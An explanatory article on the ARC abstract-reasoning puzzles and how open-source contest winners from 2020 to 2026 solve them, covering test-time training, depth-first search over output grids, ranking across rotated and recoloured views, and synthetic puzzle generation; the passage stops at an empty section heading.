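# How open-source winning solutions to the ARC abstract-reasoning puzzles work, and what they show about the ability being tested

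## The puzzles, the contest rules and the question

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of grid puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019 as a test of machine intelligence. Each puzzle, or task, includes a few demonstration pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns an input grid into an output grid. The solver has to work out the rule from these pairs and produce the exact output for a new input. People can do this with no special training, but for a long time computers could not. The best entry in the first public contest, in 2020, solved a fifth of the hidden tasks.

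Since 2024 a nonprofit, the ARC Prize Foundation, has run a yearly contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Entries run on the contest's machines with no internet connection, so they cannot pass the puzzles to a commercial model. Teams must publish their code to win prize money, so anybody can download the winning program, take out a part and run it again. Commercial labs usually publish their scores but not the systems behind them. In December 2026 four teams passed the contest's target of 85% on ARC-AGI-2, the second and harder version of the puzzles. How did their programs get the answers right, and did they use the ability Chollet set out to test?

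### One puzzle worked through

An ARC file stores each grid as rows of digits from 0 to 9, and each digit stands for a colour. To explain the format, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* uses a tiny task with three demonstration pairs and one test input:

```
                  input     output

demonstration 1    1 0       1 1
                   0 0       1 1

demonstration 2    0 0       4 4
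                   4 0       4 4

demonstration 3    0 0       6 6
                   6 0       6 6

test               0 0       ? ?
                   0 8       ? ?
```

Here 0 is the black background. The coloured cell is at the top left in the first demonstration and at the bottom left in the other two, so it is always in the left column. A solver might settle on the rule of filling the grid with the colour found in the left column. This rule gives 1s, then 4s, then 6s, which matches all three outputs. A program is demonstration-perfect if it reproduces every demonstration output, whether or not it gets the test right.

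This one gets the test wrong. The left column of the test input holds two 0s, so the program fills the grid with black. The intended rule ignores position. It finds the one coloured cell, wherever that is, and spreads its colour over the whole grid, which gives the correct answer:

```
8 8
8 8
```

A stranger rule, which adds up the four digits of the input and fills the grid with the sum, also works. It gives 1, 4 and 6 on the examples and 8 on the test. The answer is correct, but the rule makes no sense because the digits are only labels for colours. If we recolour the task by replacing every 0 with a 3, the digits of the first input add up to 10, which isn't a colour. Many solvers use rotated, mirrored or recoloured copies of a task, known as views. Each view has essentially the same rule, so a candidate rule that works in one view but fails in another probably relies on a coincidence.

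Most real tasks are far larger, with grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. The solver must choose the size of the output as well as its contents, and a single wrong cell makes the whole grid wrong. A full-sized output can be filled in 10<sup>900</sup> ways, so random guessing won't work.

### Why the tasks have to be new

Chollet explained the reasoning behind the puzzles in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, so a system is more intelligent if it needs less built-in knowledge and less practice to become good at something. He treated skill as a product of intelligence, which may be the programmers' rather than the system's. A chess program may play superbly but be unable to do anything else, because its programmers worked out how to play and wrote that into the code. Roughly, his formula takes how hard it is to generalise from what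 the system has already met to what a task demands, divides that by the sum of the system's prior knowledge and experience, and averages the result over a chosen range of tasks.

On this definition, a high score on a familiar test proves little, because a developer can increase a program's skill by building in knowledge of the task by hand or by adding training data. Chollet's example is a lookup table that matches each new situation to the nearest one it has stored. With enough recorded situations from a video game, the table will play that game well, even though it hardly generalises at all. A test of intelligence therefore needs tasks that neither the solver nor its developers have seen before. Anyone who had seen the two-by-two puzzle could write one line of code that solves it, and the score would then measure the programmer's ability.

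Solving ARC requires some prior knowledge. To prefer the rule "spread the colour" to "look in the left column", a solver needs some notion of an object and some sense of what is a coincidence. ARC assumes basic knowledge of objects, small numbers and geometry, which psychologists call Core Knowledge and children have by about the age of four. Chollet wrote that systems with more built-in knowledge should not take this kind of test, because comparing them with people would be unfair. The contest does not enforce that condition. Organisers hide the tasks and limit computing power during the run, but teams may train their models beforehand on as many ARC-like puzzles as they can invent, and the strongest teams do.

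One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) does not believe that efficient skill acquisition captures the whole intuitive notion of intelligence, but accepts that it is a manifestation of intelligence. This weaker claim is enough for judging contest solvers.

### From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2

The 1,000 original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, are divided into 400 for training, 400 for public evaluation and two hidden sets of 100. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes what went wrong with them. Together, the entries in the 2020 contest had solved 49% of the hidden tasks, mostly by brute force, trying combinations of simple grid operations until one fit. Nearly half of the test may therefore have rewarded computing power. The organisers had also used the same 100 hidden tasks in all four contests between 2020 and 2024 and had given out roughly 10,000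 scores on them, each of which leaks a little information about the tasks.

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 in the same format. The Foundation dropped the evaluation tasks that the 2020 entries had solved and wrote new ones with bigger grids, more objects and more ideas per task. Many of them combine rules. In one, the solver must crop the picture to a framed area, rescale the coloured shapes and fit each into the hole that matches it. In another, the solver must place objects one at a time, because each position depends on the one before. In a third, shapes stack on the left or right depending on the colour of their outline. Other tasks use symbols. In one, small rectangles with holes act as a key, so a shape with two holes takes the colour of the rectangle with two holes.

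The new version has 1,000 public training tasks, some of them from ARC-AGI-1, and three evaluation sets (public, semi-private and private) of 120 tasks each. Anyone can read the public set. The semi-private set is unpublished, but the Foundation uses it to test commercial models over the internet, so outside companies' systems have received its puzzles. The private set is used only to test offline contest entries. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* page describes the three sets as matched in difficulty, with expected scores less than one percentage point apart for a solver that has not overfitted (tuned itself to the public tasks).

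To do the matching, the Foundation paid 407 members of the public $115 to $150 a session, plus $5 for each correct task, to try candidate puzzles in person. Chollet and colleagues report that, on the tasks kept for the evaluation sets, people got 66% of the test grids they attempted right, and each task was solved by at least two people. The second result is the source of the frequent statement that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2. The 100% is not any one person's score, and it is partly due to selection, because the organisers threw out tasks that fewer than two people could solve. The contest's 85% target is well above the average tester's score.

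ARC-AGI-2 puzzles also take people longer than ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Chollet and colleagues report an average of 2.7 minutes per ARC-AGI-2 task. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on a successor made of interactive games, gives an average of about 5 minutes, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. The two ARC-AGI-2 averages disagree, but by either one, most people can no longer solve the puzzles at a glance.

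### What an entry must do, and with what

An entry submits two output grids for each test input, and people also get two tries. If either grid matches the true output in size and in every cell, the entry scores one point for that input; otherwise it scores zero. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page, the final score is the average over all test outputs, so a task with two test inputs can earn half marks. The documentation for the task files, ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, is stricter and counts a task as solved only when all its test grids are right.

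In the 2025 contest, each entry had four NVIDIA L4 graphics cards and 12 hours to work through 240 hidden tasks, which made up the semi-private and private sets. This allowed an average of three minutes per task, close to the time the human testers took. Case and Danger, who entered the 2026 contest, report in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that it also had 240 hidden tasks. The semi-private set determines the public standings during the season, and the private set determines the final ranking.

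The budget is tiny by commercial standards. In late 2024 OpenAI tested a preview of o3, a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers, on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. It scored 76% at an estimated $200 per task and 88% at an estimated $20,000 per task. The winner of the 2025 contest spent about 20 cents per task, though it scored much lower and the puzzles were harder. An offline team can spend as much as it likes on training beforehand, but it cannot make up for a weak method by spending more during the evaluation.

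The 2026 rules on ARC Prize's contest page also require teams to release, under a permissive licence, all the code and methods they wrote before they learn their official private score. Any outside software they build on must be open source too. At least one team has missed out on a prize because it did not publish. In 2024, a group called MindsAI had the highest score, 55.5%, but did not share its solution and so dropped out of the ranking.

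### Four techniques

Almost every solver in the contest's history uses some mixture of four techniques.

Program synthesis, which some papers call induction, means finding a program that turns each demonstration input into its output and running it on the test input. Early solvers searched within a domain-specific language, a small programming language with operations suited to grids, such as rotating, cropping, recolouring and picking the largest object. This search is difficult because there are so many combinations: a language of 100 operations allows 100 million chains of four. Newer solvers have a language model write candidate programs in an ordinary language such as Python. Ryan Greenblatt did this in 2024 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which wrote thousands of programs per task and then repaired the most promising failures.

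In direct prediction, which the papers call transduction, the solver produces the output grid without writing down any rule. A language model can do this by reading the whole task as text and continuing with the digits of the answer. It is impossible to tell from the grid alone whether the network has worked out something like a rule internally.

Test-time training adjusts a language model's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, using the demonstrations of the task it is about to answer. Normally these weights stay frozen once the model's makers have trained it. Three demonstration pairs are very little to learn from, so the solver first makes many altered versions of them. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), a report on that year's contest, observed that no direct-prediction solver with frozen weights had scored above 11% on ARC-AGI-1, while the best ones with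 test-time training passed 50%. This gap suggests that test-time training helps, but the solvers differed in other ways too, so it may not explain the whole difference.

With test-time search, the solver generates many candidates for one task and chooses among them. If the candidates are programs, the solver can run each one on the demonstrations and discard those that fail. This check is strong, but a wrong program can still pass it, as the left-column program does in the two-by-two puzzle. The solver can't check predicted grids this way because the true output is hidden, so it has to rank them by an indirect sign, such as whether the model keeps reaching the same answer across different views of the task. Some solvers also feed the errors back to improve a candidate repeatedly, which the Foundation calls a refinement loop.

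### The scores so far

The table lists the best published solver in four contests. The figures for 2020 and 2024 come from Chollet and colleagues, and the 2025 figure comes from their next report, *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). The 2026 result comes from a news account, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| Contest | Benchmark version | Best published solver | Score on the private set |
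|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | icecuber | 20% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | the ARChitects | 53.5% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | NVARC | 24.03% |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Yi-Chia Chen (team name Fields Model) | 91.25% |

Scores dropped between 2024 and 2025 because the puzzles changed. When Chollet and colleagues ran the older winners on the semi-private sets of both versions, the 2020 program scored 17% on ARC-AGI-1 and 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2, and the 2024 program scored 56% and 2.5%. They treat anything under 5% on ARC-AGI-2 as noise. On the harder puzzles, the scores of published contest solvers therefore rose from roughly zero to 24% and then to 91% in under two years.

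The ARChitects' 2024 system solved more than half of an earlier set of puzzles but almost none of ARC-AGI-2, which uses the same format and the same Core Knowledge. People take longer on ARC-AGI-2, but their performance does not drop sharply. What the system had learned did not extend to rules that combine several steps.

### Three explanations of success

The most favorable explanation of a solver's success is that it infers the rule from the demonstrations, much as a person does. If so, it should be able to solve tasks whose rules are unlike any in its training, and to reuse a rule once it has found it. A correct test grid is weak evidence of this, as the digit-sum rule illustrates. Reasoning models now score near the maximum on ARC-AGI-1, and *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a solver that gets the grid right has learned the rule as a skill it can reuse on closely related problems.

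Alternatively, the training data may already cover the rule. A solver can hardly have memorised the answers to the private tasks, which are secret, but it may have trained on thousands of puzzles built from the same ingredients. It would then need the demonstrations only to identify which familiar rule applies. Chollet and colleagues argue that the performance of today's reasoning models depends on this kind of coverage. Their most striking evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3. ARC Prize (2025) recounts that the Foundation gave the model bare digits, with no mention of ARC or colours, yet its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses. Its training data evidently included a good deal of ARC material, though the Foundation could not tell how much that helped. Contest teams deliberately create coverage by generating practice puzzles in bulk. If coverage is what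 matters, their scores should rise with the number and variety of those puzzles and fall on rules the puzzles omit.

The remaining possibility is that solvers succeed mainly through search with a checking step. A model that is usually wrong can still score well if it generates enough candidates and a reliable check picks out the correct one. The 2020 winner used search alone, with no neural network. More recently, the company Poetiq built a refinement loop around Gemini 3 Pro. ARC Prize found that the loop raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, while the cost per task rose from $0.81 to $31. If this explanation is right, a solver that loses its check or most of its candidates should lose most of its score.

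These explanations can all be true at once, and some techniques fit more than one. Test-time training appears to teach the model a rule from the demonstrations, but it may only help the model use a rule it already learned from its practice puzzles. Because the code is open, researchers can separate the two by training the same solver on fewer invented puzzles, or by switching off test-time training, and measuring how far the score falls.

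## The 2024 winner: a language model retrained on every puzzle

The ARChitects won the 2024 contest with 53.5% on the private set of ARC-AGI-1. Their solver is a language model that works purely by direct prediction. They measured its score as they added its parts one at a time, which makes it a good first case for telling the three explanations apart.

The winning solution has two versions. *The LLM ARChitect*, by Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, describes the contest entry. Their 2025 paper, *Product of Experts with LLMs*, describes a revised version, which they trained on fewer kinds of puzzle and tested on all 400 public evaluation tasks. The contest entry achieved the winning score, but most of the useful measurements come from the revision.

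### Grids as text

The team started from Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B-Base, an open NVIDIA language model with 8 billion weights. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are usually short chunks of text, and a normal vocabulary has single tokens for many two- and three-digit numbers. A row such as 1 2 3 may therefore become one token and lose its cell boundaries. The team cut the vocabulary from over 120,000 tokens to 64, so that every cell takes exactly one token. Ten of the 64 stand for the colours, one ends a row, and a few mark where grids begin and end.

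The other 48 tokens are letters of the alphabet. The team puts these letters in front of each task, and they improved the score slightly even though they carry no information about the task. Franzen and colleagues suspect that the model learned to use them as scratch space.

Writing a grid out row by row keeps horizontal neighbours next to each other in the text but can put vertical neighbours 30 tokens apart. The same pattern may therefore be easy for the model in one orientation and hard in another, so the solver uses several views of each task at almost every stage.

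### Two rounds of training

In the first round, the team trained the model on ARC-like tasks before the contest run. Most came from Re-ARC, a set of programs by Michael Hodel that generate fresh examples for each of the 400 public training tasks. The rest came from the public evaluation tasks and from ConceptARC, a collection of 176 puzzles about basic spatial ideas. The contest model saw about 368,000 training examples, each in a random view and with its demonstrations in a new order. Another model also trained on 200,000 puzzles from ARC-Heavy, a set generated by a language model. It scored 56.5%, but its run finished after the deadline.

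The second round, test-time training, took place on the contest machine. The solver can use a puzzle's demonstrations as practice questions because their outputs are given, unlike the test outputs. In the two-by-two puzzle, for instance, the model reads the first demonstration and the second input, then has to predict the second output. Training adjusts the weights to give the correct digits more probability. As in the first round, the exercises appear in random views.

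Both rounds use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones, called an adapter. This saves memory, which mattered because the team had only two NVIDIA T4 graphics cards.

The contest entry split the 100 hidden tasks into two halves, one for each graphics card, and trained on all the demonstrations in each half together. This took about 5 hours and 20 minutes of the 12 available. Training on each task separately raised the score slightly, but the team judged it too slow. The revised version does train on each task separately, starting each time from the model produced by the first round. It takes 64 training steps on the task's demonstrations, then predicts the answer. Training takes about 51 seconds per task on an NVIDIA RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card.

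### A search over output grids

Once trained, the model gives a probability for every possible next token. The simplest way to get an answer is greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. It produces only one grid, and one wrong token can spoil the rest of it. Random sampling gives more variety, but it can return the same grid repeatedly, and a grid with a 10% probability may take many draws to appear.

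The ARChitects wanted every output whose total probability stays above a cut-off. They find them with a depth-first search, which follows one partial grid as far as it can before backing up to try another:

```
search(partial_grid, p):
    if partial_grid is complete or too long:
        return partial_grid with its probability p
    results = none
    for each possible next token t:
        q = p × probability of t, given the task and partial_grid
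        if q is above the cut-off:
            add search(partial_grid + t, q) to results
    return results

begin with search(empty grid, 1)
```

Suppose the cut-off is 9% and the model, working on the two-by-two puzzle, gives the first cell a 60% chance of being 8 and a 36% chance of being 0. The other colours share the last 4%, so the search drops them. It follows the 8 branch first. If the second cell then has a 90% chance of being 8 and a 10% chance of being 0, the path 8, 8 has a probability of 54% and the search keeps it. The path 8, 0 has a probability of 6%, so the search abandons it. Later the search returns to the branch that began with 0. It may end up with two complete grids, one all 8s and one all 0s, where greedy decoding would have found only the first.

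A path's probability can only fall as more probabilities are multiplied in, so an abandoned path could never have risen back above the cut-off. The probabilities of all complete outputs add up to no more than 1, so at most 11 grids can pass a 9% cut-off in any one view. This cut-off is strict for large grids, because a 30-by-30 output needs an average probability of about 99.7% per cell to pass it.

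The solver repeats the search in up to 16 views, turns the results back to the original orientation and colours, and merges duplicates. Franzen and colleagues compared this with other ways of generating candidates on the 400 public evaluation tasks, with the same model and the same ranking method throughout:

| Method, in each of 16 views | Tasks with the right grid among the candidates | Candidates per task | Generation time (hours:minutes) | Final score with two guesses |
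|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 70.8% | 6.7 | 9:39 | 67.6% |
| Random sampling, 4 draws | 77.3% | 17.6 | 39:47 | 70.8% |
| Beam search, 4 beams | 79.0% | 34.7 | 37:36 | 71.6% |
| Depth-first search, 9% cut-off | 76.0% | 9.3 | 9:32 | 71.6% |
| Depth-first search, 0.5% cut-off | 83.5% | 84.7 | 80:56 | 71.8% |

Beam search, which extends a fixed number of partial grids in parallel, reaches the same score as depth-first search but takes about four times as long. Some of the extra time may be because the team had to run beam search in a different library. In the last row, lowering the cut-off to 0.5% put the right grid among the candidates for another 30 tasks, but the final score rose by less than one task. By then the solver was generating enough right answers but had trouble selecting them.

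### Ranking across views

To choose its two guesses, the solver computes each candidate's probability again in a new set of random views and multiplies the results. For a candidate *s* and views 1 to *m*:

score(*s*) = P<sub>1</sub>(*s*) × P<sub>2</sub>(*s*) × … × P<sub>m</sub>(*s*)

Here P<sub>1</sub>(*s*) is the probability that the model assigns to the candidate when both the task and the candidate appear in view 1, and likewise for the other views. At this stage the model only scores existing grids, which is much quicker than generating them.

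For example, suppose one candidate has probabilities of 0.25, 0.6 and 0.6 in three views, and another has 0.7, 0.05 and 0.1. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.09 for the first and 0.0035 for the second, so the first wins easily, although the second had a much higher probability in the first view. A single very low value lowers a product more than it lowers an average. A candidate with 0.6, 0.6 and 0.001 has a higher average than one with 0.3 in all three views, but its product is 75 times smaller.

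Agreement between views is evidence that a grid is correct, even though the solver has no answer to compare it with. The correct grid remains correct in every view, but many of the model's mistakes depend on the order in which it writes the cells. It has to fill in the top-left corner first, and a misplaced vertical line may look acceptable row by row. When the grid is turned on its side, the same line lies along a single row, where the error is easier to detect. A wrong grid therefore has to look plausible in every view to be accepted.

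*Product of Experts with LLMs* backs this up with a theorem, which goes back to the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Let P be the true distribution over answers and let P̄ be the geometric mean of the model's distributions in the *m* views, rescaled by a constant Z so that it adds up to 1. Taking the geometric mean instead of the plain product doesn't change the ranking. The theorem uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution approximates another:

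KL(P, P̄) = (average of KL(P, P<sub>j</sub>) over the views) + log Z

A geometric mean is never larger than an ordinary mean, so Z is at most 1 and log Z is zero or negative. The pooled distribution is therefore at least as good as the views on average, and pooling helps more when the views disagree more. Suppose one view gives the right grid a probability of 0.8, another gives it 0.3, and the same wrong grid gets the remainder in both cases. The pooled probability of the right grid is 0.57, slightly above the ordinary mean of 0.55. The theorem does not guarantee that pooling beats the best single view or that the top-ranked grid is correct.

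The ranking works well. With the same candidates at the 9% cut-off, choosing by the product of the probabilities across views solved 71.6% of tasks, compared with 68.8% for the lowest probability, 66.6% for the average and 63.5% for the highest. When the right grid was among the candidates, the product put it in the top two about 94% of the time. Franzen and colleagues conclude on the paper's summary page that these models are better at evaluating solutions than at generating them. They also trained a smaller model on 128,000 Sudoku puzzles and tested it on 1,000 new ones. It solved 53%, and whenever it generated the correct grid, the ranking picked it.

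Comparing answers across views cannot catch every mistake, however. When the two-by-two puzzle is given a quarter turn, the wrong rule "use the colour in the left column" becomes "use the colour in the top row", which fits the turned demonstrations just as well as the first version fitted the originals. If the model is using a rule like that, every view may lead to the same wrong grid. Agreement is good evidence that the model has applied its rule accurately, but weaker evidence that the rule is the intended one.

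### What each part added

For these measurements the team did the first round of training on Re-ARC alone, to avoid giving the model puzzles that resemble the evaluation tasks. They then added the parts in order, for the 8-billion-weight model and a smaller one from Meta's Llama family:

| Version of the solver | 3-billion-weight model | 8-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| First round of training only, two random samples | 14.9% | 18.3% |
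| With test-time training | 40.9% | 44.5% |
| With one candidate from each of 16 views | 52.9% | 62.5% |
| With ranking by the product over views | 59.5% | 67.6% |
| With depth-first search | 61.4% | 71.6% |

For the larger model, test-time training added 26 percentage points, and the three later steps together added 27. Most of those 27 points came from attempting each task in 16 views. The depth-first search is the cleverest part of the system, but it added only 4 points. Each measured gain depends on the order in which the parts were added, because each part builds on those before it. The views might help less, or more, without test-time training.

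The revised version scored 71.6% on public tasks, but it might not have beaten 53.5% on the private ones, since the two sets may differ in difficulty. With the same settings, it also solved 73.3% of ConceptARC, which it had not trained on this time. The whole process costs about 2 cents per task.

### MindsAI and the origin of the method

Chollet and colleagues credit Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman of MindsAI, not the ARChitects, with inventing test-time training for ARC. Cole and Osman were using it in 2023, when most people working on ARC thought neural networks were a dead end. An early version of their solver won the ARCathon, that year's ARC contest.

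*Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (Cole and Osman, 2025) reports results on the private set of ARC-AGI-1, within a limit of two hours on a single graphics card. The model, a version of the LongT5 language model, solved 5% of tasks by itself. It reached 13% when it attempted each task in several views and voted on the results, and 39% with test-time training as well. Using several views raised the score before test-time training was added, so the two do help separately.

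They also tried a smaller and a larger model, each with only about a tenth of the ARC practice. With voting, test-time training raised the small one from 5% to 12% and the large one from 18% to 26%. The medium-sized model, with full practice, gained 26 points. The benefit therefore depended little on size, but seems to have depended heavily on earlier practice with ARC-like puzzles. Cole and Osman think this practice teaches habits, such as preferring simple rules and checking a guess against the other examples, rather than supplying memorised solutions. In their view, these habits leave test-time training free to deal with what is new. The figures are equally compatible with practice covering more of the rules, and three models with one score each are too little evidence to tell which explanation is right.

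MindsAI's 2024 entry was a more heavily optimised version of this solver. It outscored the ARChitects' entry but won no prize because the team kept its code private. Cole and Osman give its score as 58%, while the official score was 55.5%. ARC Prize (2024) admitted that its prize system did not suit well-funded startups, which may have more to gain from keeping a method private than from a first prize of $25,000. Hodel, whose Re-ARC puzzles made up most of the ARChitects' training data, was on the MindsAI team that year.

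### Which ingredients test-time training needs

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined the technique more closely in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*. To create practice exercises, they hide the output of one of a task's demonstrations and train the model to predict it from the others. They repeat this for each demonstration, shuffle the order, and add rotated, reflected, recoloured and enlarged copies, making up to 250 exercises per task. They train a separate adapter for each task. The model then attempts the task in several views, and a vote within each view, followed by a vote across views, selects the final two grids.

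They tested the design on 80 public evaluation tasks with a small model of 1 billion weights, which they had already fine-tuned on ARC-like puzzles. Test-time training raised the number of solved tasks about sixfold, from 5 to 29. (The paper prints these as percentages in one passage, but its other figures only fit if they are counts.) They then changed one ingredient at a time:

| Change to the full method | Tasks lost, out of 29 |
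|---|---|
| No rotated, recoloured or otherwise altered copies | 16 |
| Single input–output pairs instead of leave-one-out exercises | 11 |
| One adapter shared by all tasks | 7 |
| No training on the outputs of the remaining demonstrations | 3 |

Altered copies matter most, which makes sense when there are only three or four grids to train on. In the second row, the model trains on single pairs. It sees the same transformation but no longer has to work it out from other examples, and more than a third of the gains disappear. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that a shared adapter does worse because ARC tasks all look alike as text and so interfere with one another. Sharing an adapter helped on a set of language tasks with written instructions. The ARChitects lost only a little by pooling 50 tasks, so the penalty evidently varies with the model and the training.

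The sixfold gain was measured from a weak starting point. With an 8-billion-weight model on all 400 public evaluation tasks, test-time training and voting raised the score from 18.3% to 47.1%, a factor of 2.6. The group reached 53.0% by applying the same procedure to a Cornell team's model, which had been trained on far more invented puzzles. The Cornell team had scored 39.3% with that model using its own, simpler form of test-time training. A joint entry that also included a program-writing model scored around 62% on the public tasks, but ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) lists only 47.5% for it on the semi-private set. Akyürek and colleagues attribute the drop to differences between the sets, and they acknowledge that the base model's original training data may have included the public tasks.

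### Solving puzzles without a written rule

Chollet had expected program synthesis to solve ARC, and the leading entries before 2024 were mostly searches for programs. The ARChitects' entry did better than all of them without generating any programs. Chollet and colleagues list the team among those that combined program synthesis with direct prediction, but the team's own report describes only direct prediction.

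Cole and Osman argue that predicting the answer grid directly is more natural than writing code to produce it. A person can usually fill in the answer faster than they can write the code, which has to be complete, free of syntax errors and correct for every input. In their early trials, models that wrote code did worse than models that predicted the grid directly.

The retrained weights may contain the puzzle's rule, but nobody has read a rule out of them. In their report on the 2025 contest, Chollet and colleagues describe test-time training as turning the weights into a solver program for the task. One result from Akyürek and colleagues fits this view. Before they applied their method, the Cornell team's direct predictor solved 42.2% of the tasks that the same team's program-writing model could solve. Afterwards it solved 73.5%. Cole and Osman name two things that test-time training might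 do. It might replace a wrong reading of the puzzle, such as "take the thinnest line", with the right one, "take the line that crosses no other". Or the model might already have the right reading and merely stop getting a cell or two wrong, which matters a lot when one wrong cell fails the task. Neither they nor Akyürek and colleagues measured how much of the gain came from each.

The experiments show that the first round of training was not enough. After training on every public training task, the 8-billion-weight model solved under a fifth of the evaluation tasks. It solved more once it was also trained on those tasks' demonstrations, and search and ranking then added about as much as this second round of training had.

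### The 2025 successor

The ARChitects first tried to improve the same design. According to the team's account, published by Lambda, the computing company that sponsored them, they began with the stronger model from the late 2024 run and trained it separately on each task. They made the search 4.7 times faster by guessing 16 to 32 tokens at once and then checking them. This let them lower the cut-off from 17% to 7%, and a similar speedup in the ranking step let them score candidates in 32 views instead of 8. With more training, more computing and a deeper search, this version reached 16.94% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 in August 2025, whereas the 2024 entry had scored 2.5% on those puzzles.

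The model still failed on some types of puzzle because it writes cells in order and can't go back to change earlier ones when a later one doesn't fit. The team saw this most clearly in tasks that require trying out arrangements or simulating a process, and in tasks with diagonal lines, which no rotation of the grid makes horizontal.

For the final entry, the team switched to LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model. It starts with a fully masked output grid and predicts all the cells together. The team trained it to restore a random share of hidden cells in some output grids. They also changed the position encoding to give the model each cell's row and column, not just its place in a line of text. They kept test-time training, with 128 steps on each task.

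The solver refines its answer in a new way. For each cell, the model produces a set of probabilities, perhaps 70% red and 30% blue. The solver feeds these probabilities back in as the next input, without choosing a colour, and adds the signal for "masked" to every cell. During training, that signal had always marked cells that needed filling in, so the model revises the whole grid. Each pass uses a different random view. After 51 passes, the solver starts again from a blank grid and runs another 51, then submits the two grids that came up most often along the way. The team discovered the masking trick five days before the deadline, too late to train the model for it.

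The design's weak point is that it needs the size of the output before it can fill it in. A second model predicts the size correctly about 85% of the time. When given the correct size, the main model solved about 30.5% of the evaluation tasks, so the team expected roughly 26% overall. The full system scored 21.67% on the public leaderboard and 16.53% on the private set. It finished second to the entry from NVARC, a team that had kept the 2024 design and trained it on many more invented puzzles.

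## The 2025 winner: a small model and a large supply of invented puzzles

NVARC won the 2025 contest with a language model half the size of the ARChitects' and more than 100,000 invented puzzles. The team's two members, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, work for NVIDIA. They kept the 2024 design, including the depth-first search and the ranking across views. Chollet and colleagues report that the entry scored 24.03% on the private set. Some accounts instead give 27.64%, its score on the public leaderboard, which uses the semi-private tasks.

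According to NVIDIA's announcement, long chains of thought were too slow for the contest. The team therefore did the heavy reasoning in advance by having larger models invent puzzles, then trained a small model on the results. During the contest, the small model "only needed to recognize and adapt patterns". That comes close to saying that the entry succeeded because its training data covered the puzzles' rules. The entry's cost of 20 cents per task also excludes most of the work, which went into creating the puzzles and training the model.

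### How to invent a puzzle

A generator can produce new rules or new examples of a known rule. Re-ARC, which supplied most of the ARChitects' practice puzzles, produces only new examples. Each of its generators draws examples of a single rule, and a second program verifies them. A generator for the two-by-two puzzle, for instance, would pick a random colour and position each time, then draw the input and output.

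BARC, the generator built by the Cornell team whose model Akyürek and colleagues borrowed, also produces new rules. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (Lemes de Oliveira, Bobokhonov and colleagues, 2025) outlines how it works. The Cornell team started with 100 training tasks, each paired with a description in words and a program. A language model reads some of the descriptions and writes a new one. The software then finds the existing puzzles with the most similar descriptions and gives the model their code. Using these examples, the model writes a program for the new puzzle, with one function that draws suitable input grids and another that turns them into outputs. The method produced up to 400,000 puzzles.

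NVARC generated its puzzles in several stages. According to NVIDIA, the team broke puzzles into concepts and used progressively stronger open-weight models to build new puzzles. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) adds that a language model wrote both the puzzles and their code, and that the team checked them by running the code.

Running the code is a useful check because one program produces all the outputs in a puzzle, so the demonstrations and the answer must follow the same rule. It doesn't show whether two puzzles with different code share a rule, or whether a solver could work out a puzzle's rule from its demonstrations. Nguyen and Trinh found no report that either was checked for BARC or NVARC.

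The finished training set had 3.26 million samples from 104,539 puzzles, an average of about 31 altered copies of each puzzle. It included Re-ARC, ConceptARC and a set of small puzzles called Mini-ARC, but about 90% of it was synthetic. That figure probably refers to samples, because NVARC's code repository lists 103,000 synthetic puzzles, which would be nearly 99% of all the puzzles. The other puzzles would then have appeared more often, on average, than the synthetic ones.

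### The model and its training on each task

NVARC started with Qwen3-4B, an open language model with 4 billion weights, and cut its vocabulary to 16 tokens, compared with the ARChitects' 64. The team then trained all the model's weights on the puzzles, whereas the ARChitects had trained only an adapter.

During the contest run, the solver trains a new adapter for each task. It combines 8 rotations and reflections with 16 recolourings to make 128 altered copies of the demonstrations, and trains on each copy once. It then searches for answers in 16 views and keeps any grid with a probability above 20%, so a view can yield at most four candidates. A candidate's score is the number of times the search found it, minus a penalty if the model gives it a low probability in eight new views.

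Each of the four graphics cards works on its own task. Nguyen and Trinh measured 9 to 23 minutes per task, including 3 to 15 minutes of test-time training. They also tried a version that froze the model's weights, skipped the search, and had a larger language model choose two answers from the model's samples. It scored 10.42% on the semi-private set, about a third of the full pipeline's score. Practice on millions of samples had therefore not taught the model to solve most of these puzzles directly. Because this version differed from the full pipeline in three ways, the test doesn't show how much of the loss came from leaving out test-time training.

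ARC Prize (2025) describes the winning entry as an ensemble of the language model and an improved version of the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with about 7 million weights that repeatedly revises its own answer. The small network probably contributed little. The original version reaches only about 8% on ARC-AGI-2 by itself, and when Nguyen and Trinh ran the released language model alone, it averaged 28.96% on the semi-private set, slightly more than the 2025 entry's 27.64%. The released model may be better than the one in that entry, however, so the small network could still have added a point or two.

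### Running the winner again

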